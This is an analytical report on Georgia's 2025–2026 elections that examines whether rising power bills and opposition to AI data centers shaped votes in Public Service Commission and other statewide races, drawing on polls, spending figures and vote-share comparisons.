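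A national poll from the Rainey Center's *Jobs Wins the Argument* also gives her some support. The most popular benefits a data center could offer a community were those that left residents with more money. Among nine arguments for data centers, the jobs argument won 65% of its matchups and the AI arms race argument won 40%. People may be willing to drop some of their objections in exchange for money, even if those objections were not about money. In Effingham County, though, free school lunches and the prospect of lower property taxes have not ended the protests.

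Bills alone therefore don't explain the hostility well. But McCorkle's argument is also about resentment that rich companies are doing well while everyone else pays. Gallup's question about energy doesn't measure that resentment, which the tax breaks and secret contracts could add to. A better test would be to ask opponents whether they would accept a data center nearby if their power bills were guaranteed not to rise. If most still said no, worry about bills would be a minor cause.

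### The October 2026 poll

The best evidence on Georgia's parties is a poll that the University of Georgia conducted for the AJC shortly before the election. Interviewers reached 1,000 likely voters by telephone from October 7 to 15, and the margin of error was 3.1 percentage points. Likely voters were registered, said they would definitely or probably vote, and had voted in at least one of the 2022 general election, the 2024 general election and the 2026 primary, according to Sabetai and Minshew (2026), in *Georgia voters share thoughts on race for governor, US Senate and issues*.

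In the poll, 61% of voters somewhat or strongly opposed building more data centers in Georgia to serve AI, including 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans. Independents were also more opposed than Republicans, according to Donastorg.

The 32-point gap between the parties is far too large to be an accident of sampling. The Republican figure of 47% opposed is less certain. If about 400 of the respondents were Republicans, the margin of error for that group would be about 5 points, so a slim majority of Republican voters could have been opposed. The other 53% were not all supporters, since they include anyone who had no opinion.

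### Why other polls show a smaller gap

Two other polls from 2026 found the parties closer together, and Republicans more opposed.

| Poll in 2026 | Who and where | Data centers in | Democrats opposed | Republicans opposed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | U.S. adults | Own area | 75% | 63% | 12 points |
| AJC, April | Likely primary voters, Georgia | Own community | Over 75% | Nearly 53% | About 22 points |
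| AJC, October | Likely voters, Georgia | Georgia | 79% | 47% | 32 points |

Gallup's party figures come from Green's *Welcome to the Data Center Election*, and the April party figures come from Bluestein. Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed a data center in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear plant. In the South, 75% opposed a data center. The Annenberg Public Policy Center put national opposition at 61%, up 12 points since the spring. Unlike Gallup's respondents, a quarter of Annenberg's said they neither supported nor opposed local data centers, so Annenberg's lower total doesn't show that opposition fell after Gallup's survey.

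Question wording probably explains much of the difference. Gallup and the AJC's April poll asked about the respondent's own area, while the October poll asked about the whole state. A Republican may think data centers are good for Georgia but not want one nearby. An August poll in Pennsylvania asked whether the United States should build data centers for AI. Six in ten likely voters were opposed, but just over half of Republicans were in favor, according to The Inquirer (2026). Answers can also depend on the kind of project described. A survey for the environmental group Climate Power found voters hesitant about data centers in their community but receptive to local ones powered by clean energy, according to Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026).

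Answers also depend on where people live. The Texas Politics Project found that 62% of rural Texans opposed data centers in their communities, compared with 45% of those in cities, where there is less room to build them.

The campaign may also have widened the gap between Georgia's parties on data centers. By October, the Democratic candidate for governor, but not the Republican, was calling for a statewide pause. Republican opposition fell from nearly 53% in the AJC's April poll to 47% in October, while Democratic opposition rose slightly. But the April poll covered primary voters and asked about data centers in their own communities, so differences in the voters and the question could explain the entire change. A pollster would need to ask the same voters both questions to separate these effects.

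Republican opposition persisted nationally. In mid-August, a Heatmap poll of registered voters found 75% opposed to a data center near their community, according to TechRadar. Among Republicans, opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 points. But strong opposition was less common among Republicans than Democrats in Gallup's survey, at 39% compared with 56%. This matters for elections because a mild objection is less likely to affect someone's vote.

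### What "bipartisan" gets right

Opposition to data centers in Georgia is real in both parties and goes well beyond polls. Blankenship (2026) reported for NPR, in *Georgia voters find solidarity in their opposition to data centers*, that rural Republican voters have joined Democrats against them. Coweta's commissioners rejected a project, Bulloch's have imposed a pause, and Republican state senators voted to end a tax break their own governor defends. But the October poll doesn't support the claim that the parties are equally opposed, or that most Georgia Republicans want data center construction in the state to stop.

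Georgians agree more about who should pay for data centers than about whether to build them. In AARP's poll, 85% of voters aged 50 and over wanted state policymakers to make sure that households don't bear the cost of serving large data centers. If about half of those voters were Republicans, most Republicans must have agreed, because only 15% of the whole group disagreed or were unsure. Chuck Hufstetler, a Republican state senator, sponsored a bill that would have written such a protection into law, but it failed. According to Georgia Recorder (2026), he said people across the political spectrum wanted this protection and that Georgia Power's redacted contracts were not enough.

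Nationally, Republican officials tend to object to tax incentives and strain on the power grid, while Democrats are more likely to raise concerns about the environment and resource use, according to a Data Center Watch report that Teirstein and Yoder cite. The two groups can easily work together against a particular project, since each only has to vote no, but they may find it much harder to agree on a law. Repealing tax incentives, for instance, would satisfy many of the Republicans but do little about water or noise.

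The alliance could also break down as the parties take sides. Megan Mullin, who studies public policy at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Teirstein and Yoder that partisanship tends to overwhelm an issue once it attracts broad political attention. Beauchamp saw this happen with fracking, a way of extracting natural gas that New York banned in 2014 and that only five states ban today. He said many Republicans opposed it at first, before it slowly became a partisan issue.

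## How candidates and outside groups campaigned on bills and data centers

Candidates in 2026 often talked about power bills and data centers as one problem, but no office in Georgia controls both. The PSC sets Georgia Power's rates but has no say over whether a company builds a data center, as WABE reported in *Tolbert wins Republican nomination for Georgia Public Service Commission seat*. Counties and cities decide most zoning cases, the legislature writes the tax breaks, and the governor can veto legislation. Candidates for almost any office could therefore promise to do something about data centers, even if they could do little about power bills.

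### From rate increases to data centers

The campaign against high bills first focused on rate increases. In the 2025 PSC races, Georgia Conservation Voters and its allies spent more than $3 million and contacted nearly 1.8 million voters, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). Their slogan, "They Raised Your Bill," fairly described what the Republican commissioners had done and didn't depend on any claim about data centers.

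Data centers soon became a campaign issue too. In January 2026, six candidates ran in a special election for a state Senate seat that had long favored Republicans. A developer had proposed a $21 billion technology campus on about 1,600 acres near Forsyth, and the candidates argued about its use of energy, water and land, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How data centers are rattling a Georgia Senate special election* (2026).

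The legislature then gave challengers more to criticize. It considered 20 bills on data centers and passed none, according to a SaportaReport column. State Senator Chuck Hufstetler, a Republican, joined Democrats in trying to force through stronger protections for other electricity customers. Republican Senate leaders, including Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones, blocked the attempt by abruptly adjourning for the day, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

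Much of the early advertising about data centers targeted Jones, who was running for governor. According to an NPR analysis carried in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), campaigns and outside groups spent $12.8 million from January through August on nine ads that mentioned data centers in the Georgia governor's race, more than in any other race NPR examined. Six of the nine urged people not to vote for Jones. Some of these, from a group called Georgians for Integrity, presented data centers as a sign of his alleged corruption. Jones lost the Republican runoff in June to Rick Jackson, a healthcare billionaire.

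NPR's national totals suggest how lopsided this early spending was. Ads supporting Republicans accounted for more than $22 million, over half of it in Georgia, while Georgia's total for both parties was roughly $13.5 million. At least four-fifths of the Georgia money therefore supported Republicans. So before September, Georgians probably heard about data centers mostly from Republicans attacking another Republican. (The analysis left out PSC races, and it counted the full cost of any ad that mentioned data centers, even briefly.)

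### Bottoms's pause and Jackson's conditions

Keisha Lance Bottoms, the Democratic nominee for governor and a former mayor of Atlanta, wanted a statewide pause on data centers while officials studied their effects on electric bills, local utilities and nearby communities. She told reporters at a Georgia Chamber of Commerce lunch in August that the state didn't have enough facts to decide what to do next. But she indicated she would not support a permanent halt, and said some rural leaders had told her data centers helped them balance their budgets, according to WABE's *Bottoms, Jackson offer competing visions on data centers, Medicaid expansion*.

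Jackson opposed a statewide pause. *Where they stand* (Bunch, 2026) lists five conditions he wanted every project to meet: local support, an analysis of its financial benefits, full payment of its utility costs, an agreement to be open about its operations, and strict environmental standards. At the August lunch he said every community should control whether it has a data center, "full stop." He also thought data centers could pay enough tax for some counties to eliminate property taxes for everyone else.

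Governor Brian Kemp had attacked the pause in June as a threat to the state's economy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kemp warns Lance Bottoms’s anti-data center approach dangerous for Georgia* (2026). Democrats responded by pointing to Texas, where Republican Governor Greg Abbott had paused approvals for hundreds of projects, most of them data centers, until grid officials finished a set of audits.

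Katie Frost, a Republican strategist, raised the more practical objection that a moratorium solves nothing unless the state has a new policy ready when it ends (Buis, 2026, *Data Center Debate Draws Contrast Between Democrats and GOP in Georgia*). Bottoms could reply that the study was meant to produce that policy. But lawmakers had just failed to agree on any of 20 bills, and lack of information was probably not the only reason.

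Jackson's conditions had a different weakness, because almost everything depended on who judged whether they were met. Georgia Power already says large data centers pay their full costs, so a rule requiring them to do so would change nothing unless the state also decided how to calculate those costs. "Local support" is just as open to interpretation. In Effingham County, commissioners approved OpenAI's site plan while residents shouted at them. The project passes the test if officials' support is enough, but might fail if residents have the final say.

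The two plans differed on whether construction could continue, which matters to people who live near a proposed site. A pause would make developers wait even where local officials wanted the project, while Jackson's plan would let a project go ahead if it met the conditions.

The two plans offered less of a choice to voters worried about power bills, because neither would cancel the 9,900 MW of supply that the PSC had approved. A long pause could raise bills if it left fewer data centers to help pay for plants already under construction, though it could also prevent the next round of plants.

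In September the Georgia Chamber, a business group, endorsed Jackson and launched a six-figure ad campaign in favor of data centers (Bluestein, 2026, *Bottoms, Jackson clash over data centers. Both have history with the industry*). In its 30-second ad, the Chamber promised a stronger tax base, better schools and reliable service.

The parties in the Senate race divided similarly. Mike Collins, the Republican challenging Senator Jon Ossoff, called data centers a local matter and spoke of an AI race with China. After visiting the OpenAI site, Georgia's other senator, Raphael Warnock, a Democrat who was not on the ballot, supported a statewide pause with some exceptions.

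### Candidates with their own ties to data centers

By October, several candidates had to explain their own connections to the industry. In *Growth of data centers becomes a defining issue of the midterms*, a Georgia Recorder story that Rough Draft Atlanta ran on October 19, Rocha (2026) described the scrutiny of candidates' data center interests and how nominees from both parties responded.

Jackson had the largest known investment. His state financial disclosure listed him as head of Datahub Developers, a company planning a $6 billion data center on nearly 600 acres in Bowie County, Texas. The company negotiated a $12 million land purchase from local governments under a confidentiality provision, according to *A Texas data center project* (Bluestein, 2026). County commissioners approved the sale at a packed meeting in August, and officials signed the deed on September 11.

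Some residents welcomed the investment, but others said Jackson had done in Texas what he was promising to prevent in Georgia. Christal Prince, who was fighting data centers in the county, said, "Well nobody asked us."

Bottoms called on Jackson to sell his data center investments and later ran a TV ad about the project. Jackson's spokesman, Garrison Douglas, said Jackson had publicly disclosed a "passive investment," that local people had recruited him, and that the project followed Texas law. The campaign said he no longer had a management or board role and had not invested in any other data centers, but he kept a sizable stake. His role may have been passive by late September, but he had been running the company until recently.

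The site is in Texas, where a Georgia governor's decisions would not directly affect it, so the conflict of interest is weaker than for a project in Georgia. The project is more useful as evidence of what Jackson meant by local support. Elected officials in Bowie County agreed to the sale, but many residents still felt they had no say.

Jackson's campaign also accused Bottoms of hypocrisy. In 2018, as mayor, she led Atlanta's economic development authority when it approved a tax break worth at least $1 million for Coda, a Georgia Tech building that includes a data center for high-performance computing. She had once advocated for that data center, according to *Bottoms’ data center stance reflects a fast-changing Georgia debate* (Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026). Bottoms' campaign replied that the Coda data center was very different from the huge sites companies now propose. This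 defense is reasonable, since the data center fits inside an office building.

Jackson also demanded a list of Bottoms's past consulting clients, and a spokesperson called her a "two-faced, double-talking politician." Bottoms said she would release the list when Jackson released his own records. The demand was not evidence that she had worked for a data center company.

Brian Strickland, the Republican nominee for attorney general, had a stake in a proposed $1.2 billion data center on his family's land in Henry County, south of Atlanta, according to Hamilton (2026), in *Brian Strickland data center project*. Neighbors saw a zoning notice in late 2023 and learned from the documents that Strickland, a state senator who lived next door, was involved. "We're not tree huggers," said Jean Kesinger, a neighbor who identifies as a Republican. She objected to the project because of its possible health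 effects.

Strickland said publicly that local governments should decide where data centers go after listening to their constituents. He also campaigned on his childhood on the farm, and wrote that he became a lawyer after watching his parents fight the local government when it took some of their land. Voters could fairly ask how that fit with a project his neighbors opposed.

Before Burt Jones lost the Republican runoff, critics similarly accused him of favoring data centers because his family had an interest in a real estate development that was trying to attract them. In a statement after the legislative session, Jones called it unfortunate that the House had not acted and said ratepayers "should not foot the bill" for data centers' energy. He did not address his family's investment in the statement.

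### The two PSC races

District 3 voters could compare the records of Fitz Johnson and Peter Hubbard, who had replaced Johnson on the commission. Johnson had been a commissioner during the six rate increases and had voted for the 9,900 MW expansion. Hubbard had tried to reopen that vote and had opposed the first version of the OpenAI contract.

During the 2025 campaign, Johnson's spokeswoman said he had focused on keeping Georgia's energy rates below the national average (The Current, 2025). But rates can be below average and still rise quickly, and people are more likely to notice an increase in their own bill than how Georgia's rates compare with other states'.

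The difference was harder to see in District 5, the open seat. Josh Tolbert, the Republican, is an engineer who said the PSC needed a "nerd." He had never voted to raise power bills, so the slogan from 2025 didn't apply to him. He also agreed with Democrats that the commission could do more to protect households and small businesses from data center costs. He told Buis that legislation in the state Senate and pledges to protect ratepayers would not fully solve the problem, and that the PSC had to make sure data centers' indirect costs "are not being passed on to the ratepayer."

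Shelia Edwards, the Democrat, campaigned alongside Hubbard. Swartz (2026) reports in *Georgia green group's effort in PSC election boosted by outside climate groups* that their supporters expected a Democratic majority to lower bills and move Georgia Power away from fossil fuels. Voters who cared about the source of the power therefore had a clearer choice than those who only wanted data centers to pay their own costs. Thomas Blooming, a Libertarian, was also on the ballot.

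The District 5 race was more important than the candidates' statements alone would suggest because it could affect control of the commission. Republicans needed to win only one of the two seats to keep their majority. If Hubbard and Tolbert had both won, the commission would have had three Republicans and two Democrats, and Tolbert could have decided any vote that split the others by party. Voters could have expected him to side with the Democrats on data center costs if they believed his promise on that issue. Otherwise, they had to assume that the majority behind the expansion would survive.

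NPR found that Republicans and Democrats outside Georgia were also making largely the same case in their ads, that data centers get too many tax breaks, raise electricity bills and need stricter rules. An anonymous Republican operative told NPR that the most popular answer in the party's research was to allow data centers "as long as they pay for their own energy." Few voters would disagree with that position, but it leaves open how to divide the cost of a power plant.

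### More than $5 million from outside groups

Outside groups put more than $5 million into the two PSC races, according to Swartz. Pro-industry groups spent over $3 million of that supporting Tolbert. Climate groups raised more than $2 million for Hubbard, Edwards and other Democrats.

Most of Tolbert's outside support came from Powering Georgia's Future. The group had spent $2.5 million, including $1.5 million in the previous two weeks, when Swartz and Wickert (2026) examined its filings in October for *Outside groups are spending millions to back GOP candidate for Georgia PSC*. Its only donor was Competence Matters, a nonprofit that its organizers had formed in late July. Competence Matters doesn't have to name its own donors and had not filed any campaign disclosures when the article appeared.

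Public records show that Rick Thompson, a political consultant who once led the state ethics commission, chaired Powering Georgia's Future. They list Bryan Tyson, an election lawyer who had represented the state when it defended statewide PSC elections in court, as the registered agent for Competence Matters. Neither man's role shows who funded the groups. *Unnamed donors pump money into Georgia Public Service Commission race* (Landers, 2026) reported that the donors were still secret days before the election.

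"Pro-industry" is the newspaper's description of these groups. The filings don't show whether the money came from utilities, data center developers, fuel companies or people with no business before the PSC. The source of the money matters more in a PSC race than in most others because commissioners rule directly on particular companies' profits and costs.

The ads for Tolbert were about expertise. One warned that people's lights and jobs were at stake and said the choice was between "unqualified commissioners" and "leaders who know what they're doing." The website of Competence Matters called for energy decisions based on "real technical competence," and Tolbert's campaign page promised to bring "technical competence" to the PSC. The similar wording doesn't prove coordination, since an outside group can copy a candidate's public message. Tolbert said he learned of Powering Georgia's Future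 from its texts and ads.

The Energy and Policy Institute, a utility watchdog, identified Christopher Drummond, whose father ran the coal company Drummond, as a supporter of Tolbert since an earlier run for the state Senate. In 2025, The Current found that energy workers had given thousands of dollars to Republican commissioners. Voters can learn something about a candidate's supporters from named donations like these, but the amounts were tiny compared with the anonymous money in 2026.

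The main group on the Democratic side was the Georgia Conservation Voters Action Fund. It raised more than $2 million over the election cycle, much of it from the national League of Conservation Voters and the Green Advocacy Project. Smaller donors included the Jane Fonda Climate PAC and Movement Voter PAC. The fund reported spending over $1.3 million in one two-week period in October.

Brionté McCorkle acknowledged that her group's outside funders were typically based in New York and California but denied that they controlled its strategy. She said the group had asked them to invest in a plan it had already built.

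Under that plan, the group first talked to voters about their bills, not Georgia's need for clean energy. "We lead with, 'Hey, your bills are too high,'" McCorkle said. The climate groups then blamed the high bills on fossil fuels from power plants and pipelines. This was partly right, but the Vogtle reactors, which burn no fossil fuel, had added almost as much to bills as fuel had.

Democrats also had industry support. The country's leading solar trade group backed Hubbard and Edwards, who could give the PSC a majority more favorable to solar power, according to Canary Media's *Solar industry spends to flip control of Georgia utility commission*. Both solar and gas companies could gain from a majority that favors their industry.

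In October, Swartz and Wickert calculated that pro-industry groups were outspending clean energy and consumer groups by four to one. The final ratio was roughly three to two, but the totals are not quite comparable because the $2 million is what climate groups raised, and some of it went to Democrats running for governor, senator and other offices. Tolbert probably had a larger advantage in his own race than the totals suggest.

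### Cyndie Hutchings's campaign for the state House

Cyndie Hutchings, an activist against data centers, ran as a Democrat against Vance Smith, a longtime Republican state representative from a district southwest of Atlanta. Democrats hoped to move closer to a majority in the 180-member House, and Hutchings could use the failed legislation against Smith. She told the AP that voters needed to elect legislators who would undo the laws "enabling all of this."

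Hutchings was running for an office with some power over the issue, since only the legislature can repeal the data center tax breaks. A new member would have one of 180 votes in the House, but that vote would affect data centers more directly than a PSC commissioner's vote on rates.

She believed that opposition to data centers could swing elections, and said lifelong Republicans were telling her that the issue had changed how they saw everything. Judy Mullis, a former Republican who was fighting a data center near Newnan, said she had voted for Democrats "for the first time ever" in the 2025 PSC election.

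Accounts like these show that some Republicans switched, but not how many. Candidates tend to hear from people who already agree with them, and Mullis cared enough about data centers to become an activist, while most voters don't attend zoning meetings.

Stewart Bragg, a political consultant, doubted that data centers themselves would sway voters that fall. But he told Buis that "the issues surrounding them absolutely could," citing power bills, water use, infrastructure and quality of life. He thought affordability and accountability would make the stronger argument. McCorkle's group, which wanted the opposite result from most Georgia Republicans, had already built its campaign around affordability.

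## Whether power bills and data centers changed votes

On November 3, 2026, Democrat Peter Hubbard won 56.4% of the vote in the PSC's District 3, and Democrat Shelia Edwards won 55.3% in District 5. Democrats will hold three of the commission's five seats from January. But they also won the nine other statewide races that day, including several for offices unrelated to electricity, so the PSC wins don't prove that voters were angry about power bills.

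Reports disagree about how long Democrats had been out of power at the PSC. Jones gives 30 years, while Rocha (2026), in *Democrats gain control of Georgia board that regulates utilities*, gives 20. Sanders (2026), in *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait*, gives both nearly three decades and 2006. The longer figure is almost certainly right. Democrats lost their majority in the mid-1990s, and the commission became entirely Republican around 2006, so the shorter figures seem to count from the last Democratic commissioner instead of the last Democratic majority. (The PSC was also an early Republican foothold in Georgia. Bobby Baker won a seat in 1992, before his party came to dominate the state, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republicans see warning signs, Ossoff sees hope*.)

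### The case that bills and data centers moved voters

On November 30, Rough Draft Atlanta published "Data center hostility motivates voters" (Bethea, 2026) in the opinion column *Above the Waterline*. Its summary described a bipartisan backlash in Georgia and across the country, and fears of rising utility costs.

Advocates had said much the same on election night. Codi Norred, who runs Georgia Interfaith Power & Light, told Swartz that the result showed "just how much people care about data centers and rising power bills." Brionté McCorkle of Georgia Conservation Voters said Georgians "didn't flip this Commission by accident" and credited years of organizing. In *2026 Election Outcomes, Clean Energy & Data Centers*, Carnevale reports that the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy called the vote an "unambiguous message" about affordable energy and accountable data centers. All three groups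 have fought Georgia Power's plans, so they would benefit if commissioners treat the election as a mandate.

The election results also support their argument. After the six rate increases, voters removed both Republicans up for election in 2025, and a year later they ended the party's majority. Few issues connect an official's decision so directly to a monthly bill.

The Republican primary of May 2026 also fits this account. Fitz Johnson, who had served on the commission during the increases, beat Brandon Martin by only 3,042 votes out of about 776,000, or 50.2% to 49.8%. A national swing toward Democrats can't easily explain why nearly half of Republican primary voters rejected a former commissioner. But Johnson had lost badly to Hubbard six months earlier and faced a legal challenge over whether he lived in the district, so some Republicans may just have wanted a stronger candidate.

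### The case for a national wave

Jordan Fuchs, a longtime Republican consultant in Georgia, thought voters were responding to Washington. Fuchs told Bluestein (2026), in *A ‘bloodbath.’ Georgia Democrats sweep statewide offices in historic political upheaval*, that they wanted leaders who cared about "gas and groceries and not ballrooms and reflecting pools." Debbie Dooley, a former tea party leader, called the election "definitely a referendum on Donald Trump." These explanations may be convenient too, because blaming Washington shifts blame away from Georgia's Republicans, and Dooley had already become a critic of the president.

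The breadth of the defeat is better evidence than either quotation. Agriculture Commissioner Tyler Harper and Insurance Commissioner John King both lost, although neither sets power rates or approves data centers. In each of the eight races for state offices other than the PSC, the Democratic share rose by at least 8.4 points from 2022, and the Republican share fell by at least 6.7. (The changes differ because minor-party candidates took some of the vote in 2022.) Anger at the president's party could explain all eight results, while anger at the PSC could explain them only if voters also blamed officials who had no part in its decisions.

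Democrats were also more enthusiastic well before November. Both parties had contested primaries for District 5 in May, and about 1,001,000 people voted in the Democratic one, compared with 778,000 in the Republican one. Democrats cast 56% of those ballots, close to Edwards's share in the general election.

Journalists covering the results also focused mainly on Trump to explain them. Bluestein, Lamm and Minshew (2026), in *Behind the collapse of the Republican coalition in Georgia*, asked whether the sweep was a temporary backlash against him or the start of a political realignment. In *Democratic rout reshapes Georgia’s political landscape*, Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) reported that the columnist Patricia Murphy thought Rick Jackson probably lost the governor's race by attending a Trump rally in mid-October. One rally is unlikely to have caused a 363,000-vote defeat, but Murphy's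 theory fits the broader view that Republicans lost mainly because of Trump.

These two accounts overlap. Fuchs was talking about the cost of living, which includes power bills. Someone who votes against the president's party because everything costs too much may be thinking of the power bill as well as groceries. The remaining dispute is whether power bills and data centers won Democrats votes they would not have received anyway.

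### The 2025 races

The PSC elections of November 2025 are a cleaner test because no other statewide office was on the ballot, so nobody had come to the polls to choose a senator or governor.

Hubbard and Alicia Johnson each won nearly 63% of the vote (Amy, 2025, *Democrats had such a big election night they even booted Republicans*). Those were the largest statewide victories for Georgia Democrats in more than 20 years. Their shares were almost identical even though one Republican opponent, Tim Echols, had served since 2011 and the other, Fitz Johnson, was appointed in 2021. Voters therefore seem to have judged the commission or the party more than the individual candidates.

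Echols said Democrats "did a good job focusing everything on that power bill." His opinion carries some weight because he had no reason to flatter the people who had just beaten him. But Fortune (2025) reported that no exit polls showed whether people had data centers in mind when they voted. The 2025 campaign focused on rate increases, so the result is better evidence about bills than about data centers.

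Republicans called the result a fluke. Turnout was only 30% of what it had been in the 2024 presidential election, and city elections in Atlanta and elsewhere drew Democrats to the polls. The Washington Examiner also cautioned that off-year elections often favor the party that doesn't hold the White House.

Turnout could in principle explain the whole result. Suppose 100 people voted in 2024, 50 for each party, and 30 of them voted again in 2025. If those 30 were 19 Democrats and 11 Republicans, Democrats would win 63% of the vote without anyone changing sides.

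*19 ÷ (19 + 11) ≈ 63%*

In this example, 38% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans returned. The same gap could even explain the most surprising local result. Democrats won Columbia County, a suburb of Augusta that Trump had carried by 62% to 37% the year before. If 38% of his opponents' voters and 22% of his own had turned out there, Democrats would have won by a hair:

| Columbia County, per 100 voters in 2024 | Voted in 2024 | Assumed to return | Votes in 2025 |
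|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 37 | 38% | 14.1 |
| Republican | 62 | 22% | 13.6 |

Power bills could still have affected the result. They may have raised turnout among Democrats, which Atlanta's city elections can't explain in a county on the other side of the state. Some Republicans who were annoyed about their bills but unwilling to vote for a Democrat may also have stayed home. Each of them would have helped Democrats half as much as a Republican who switched sides.

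Early voting lagged in important Republican areas, and Republicans hoped to recover when turnout jumped on election day. But Democrats won easily among election-day voters as well, so low turnout on one particular day doesn't explain the result either. Democrats flipped 22 counties. Persuasion also played some part, since former Republicans such as Judy Mullis switched.

Individual voters also gave mixed reasons. Angela Ford of Stone Mountain told Amy she had heard "a lot of bad things about Georgia Power," although she bought her electricity from a cooperative. Ed McElveen, also of Stone Mountain, stayed with the Republican incumbents because he wanted somebody who knew the job.

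### The same two candidates a year later

Hubbard and Fitz Johnson ran against each other again in 2026, when more than 4.1 million people voted. Hubbard's share of the vote fell from nearly 63% to 56.4%.

Republicans were therefore partly right about 2025. With the same two candidates, Democrats did about 6.5 points worse when many more people voted. But base rates had also stayed frozen, typical bills had fallen slightly in June, and many voters were choosing a senator and governor on the same ballot. Some of the anger may have faded, or straight-party voting may have mattered more.

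But Johnson lost by more than 530,000 votes in an ordinary electorate, where he should have had a good chance if 2025 had been only a fluke.

Three months before the election, voters did not seem to have strong opinions about the candidates. A Quantus Insights poll of 815 likely voters, conducted from July 29 to August 1, had Hubbard ahead of Johnson by 39% to 38% and Edwards ahead of Josh Tolbert by 40% to 38%. One in five voters was undecided in each race. Both leads were well within the 3.6-point margin of error, and Hubbard did no better than Edwards, who had never sat on the commission. Either most of the undecided voters later chose Democrats or the poll had underestimated Democratic support.

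### How the PSC candidates compared with other Democrats

If voters were especially angry about power bills, Democrats running for the PSC should have done better than Democrats running for other offices. They did only slightly better.

| Office | Democrat | Democratic share | Incumbent in the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Senate | Jon Ossoff | 59.0% | Democrat |
| **PSC District 3** | **Peter Hubbard** | **56.4%** | **Democrat** |
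| Lieutenant governor | Josh McLaurin | 56.0% | None |
| Secretary of state | Penny Brown Reynolds | 55.7% | None |
| Attorney general | Tanya Miller | 55.6% | None |
| **PSC District 5** | **Shelia Edwards** | **55.3%** | **None** |
| Labor commissioner | Nikki Porcher | 54.6% | Republican |
| School superintendent | Lydia Powell | 54.6% | Republican |
| Governor | Keisha Lance Bottoms | 54.3% | None |
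| Insurance commissioner | Keisha Waites | 54.3% | Republican |
| Agriculture commissioner | Katherine Juhan-Arnold | 53.8% | Republican |

The eight state offices outside the PSC average 54.9%. Hubbard finished about 1.5 points above that average and Edwards about 0.5 points above it. (The District 5 total includes only Edwards and Tolbert. It is about as large as the totals for other offices, so any votes for the Libertarian, Thomas Blooming, would probably lower her share by less than half a point.)

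Even these small leads shrink when the comparison accounts for incumbency. Republican incumbents defended four of the eight offices, and their Democratic opponents averaged 54.4%. Democrats averaged 55.7% in the three open seats below governor, slightly more than Edwards won in her own open seat. Including the open governor's race lowers that average to 55.4%, almost exactly her share. So there is no sign that Edwards gained extra votes by running for the PSC.

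Hubbard was an incumbent, and incumbents did somewhat better than other candidates that day. The four Republican incumbents lost, but their vote share was 1.4 points higher than that of Republicans running for the three open seats below governor. Hubbard beat the Democratic average for those open seats by 0.7 points. If being an incumbent helped him half as much as it helped them, it would account for his whole advantage. It may have helped him less, since he had been in office for just ten months and few voters can name a commissioner.

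The table is also consistent with a weaker version of the argument about bills. Johnson had approved the rate increases and Tolbert had not, so voters angry about bills had more reason to reject Johnson, and Hubbard ran about a point ahead of Edwards. But Hubbard's incumbency, the dispute over Johnson's residence and the millions that outside groups spent on Tolbert could also have produced that gap.

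Democrats won 56.2% of all votes in Georgia for the U.S. House and 55.6% for the state House, which suggests that Hubbard and Edwards did about as well as an ordinary Democrat. Seats where only one party ran a candidate can distort those totals, though.

### What this comparison can miss

Comparing offices can reveal an effect only if it was stronger for the PSC than for other offices. If anger about bills and data centers gave every Democrat an extra three points, every share in the table would be three points higher, but the gaps between them would stay the same.

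Power bills and data centers could plausibly have hurt Republicans across the ballot. Bottoms campaigned for a data center pause, Ossoff promised to lower the cost of living, and Democrats attacked the Republican legislature for failing to pass any of its data center bills. Many voters also don't know which office controls what, so someone who blamed Republicans for a power bill could easily have voted against all of them.

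That wider effect would be most likely to show up in the governor's race, which had the clearest disagreement about data centers and some of the heaviest advertising on the subject. If the issue had been a powerful advantage, Bottoms might have done better than other Democrats, but she did slightly worse than average. Jackson spent more than $200 million of his own money against her, which may have hidden a benefit from the pause. People also vote for governor on many issues that hardly arise in a race for labor commissioner.

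Republicans with ties to data centers did not visibly lose votes over them either. Jackson, with his stake in the Texas project, won 45.7% of the vote. Brian Strickland, whose family land was the site of a proposed data center, won 44.4% in the race for attorney general. Tim Fleming won 44.3% for secretary of state and Greg Dolezal 44.0% for lieutenant governor, also in open seats. This comparison is crude because many voters probably never heard about Strickland's land, and Jackson was far better known than the other three. But if hostility to data centers had been strong enough to decide statewide races, Jackson in particular should have done worse.

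### What voters told pollsters

AI data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters nationally, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). They were not the most important issue, but that share is high for a subject that barely featured in elections a few years ago. Large majorities nationally and in every Senate battleground opposed having a data center built in their community.

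CBS News concluded that this opposition helped Democrats, because most opponents of data centers voted for them. That doesn't necessarily follow. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's October poll, 79% of Georgia's Democrats and 47% of its Republicans opposed more data centers. If the parties had equal numbers of voters and everyone voted for their own party, 63% of opponents would still vote Democratic:

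*79 ÷ (79 + 47) ≈ 63%*

So most opponents of data centers would support Democrats even if the issue had changed no votes. To find an effect, a pollster would have to compare otherwise similar people, such as Republicans who voted for Trump in 2024, and see whether those who opposed data centers were more likely to switch to Democrats.

CBS found that most Republicans also opposed a data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. This comes closer to testing whether data centers changed votes. For most of these voters, the issue did not outweigh party loyalty. The exit poll does not rule out that a minority switched, which could matter in a close race.

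A survey by Hart Research for the advocacy group Climate Power points more strongly toward an effect. By election day, voters in battleground districts preferred Democrats on data centers by 21 points, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power said that in August neither party had an advantage. Voters also blamed data centers more than any other cause, including oil and gas companies and Trump, for making energy prices worse.

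The timing suggests that the campaign changed opinions. Democrats paid for $234 million of the $311 million in advertising that mentioned AI data centers nationwide, so many voters heard mostly their side. But people who have already chosen a party often say they prefer it on other issues too, so the 21-point advantage could be partly a result of the Democratic wave rather than a cause of it. Climate Power also had an interest in the answer because it was urging the new Democratic majority in Congress to regulate data centers. The survey covered battleground districts around the country and was not a poll of Georgia.

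There is less evidence about Georgia voters. Main Street Independent's *Exit polls show affordability a top issue for many Georgia voters* (2026) relays BBC reporting on those polls. But affordability also includes rent, food, gasoline and insurance, and a household could easily have been more upset about any of those than about a power bill that had just fallen slightly.

### Precincts and split tickets

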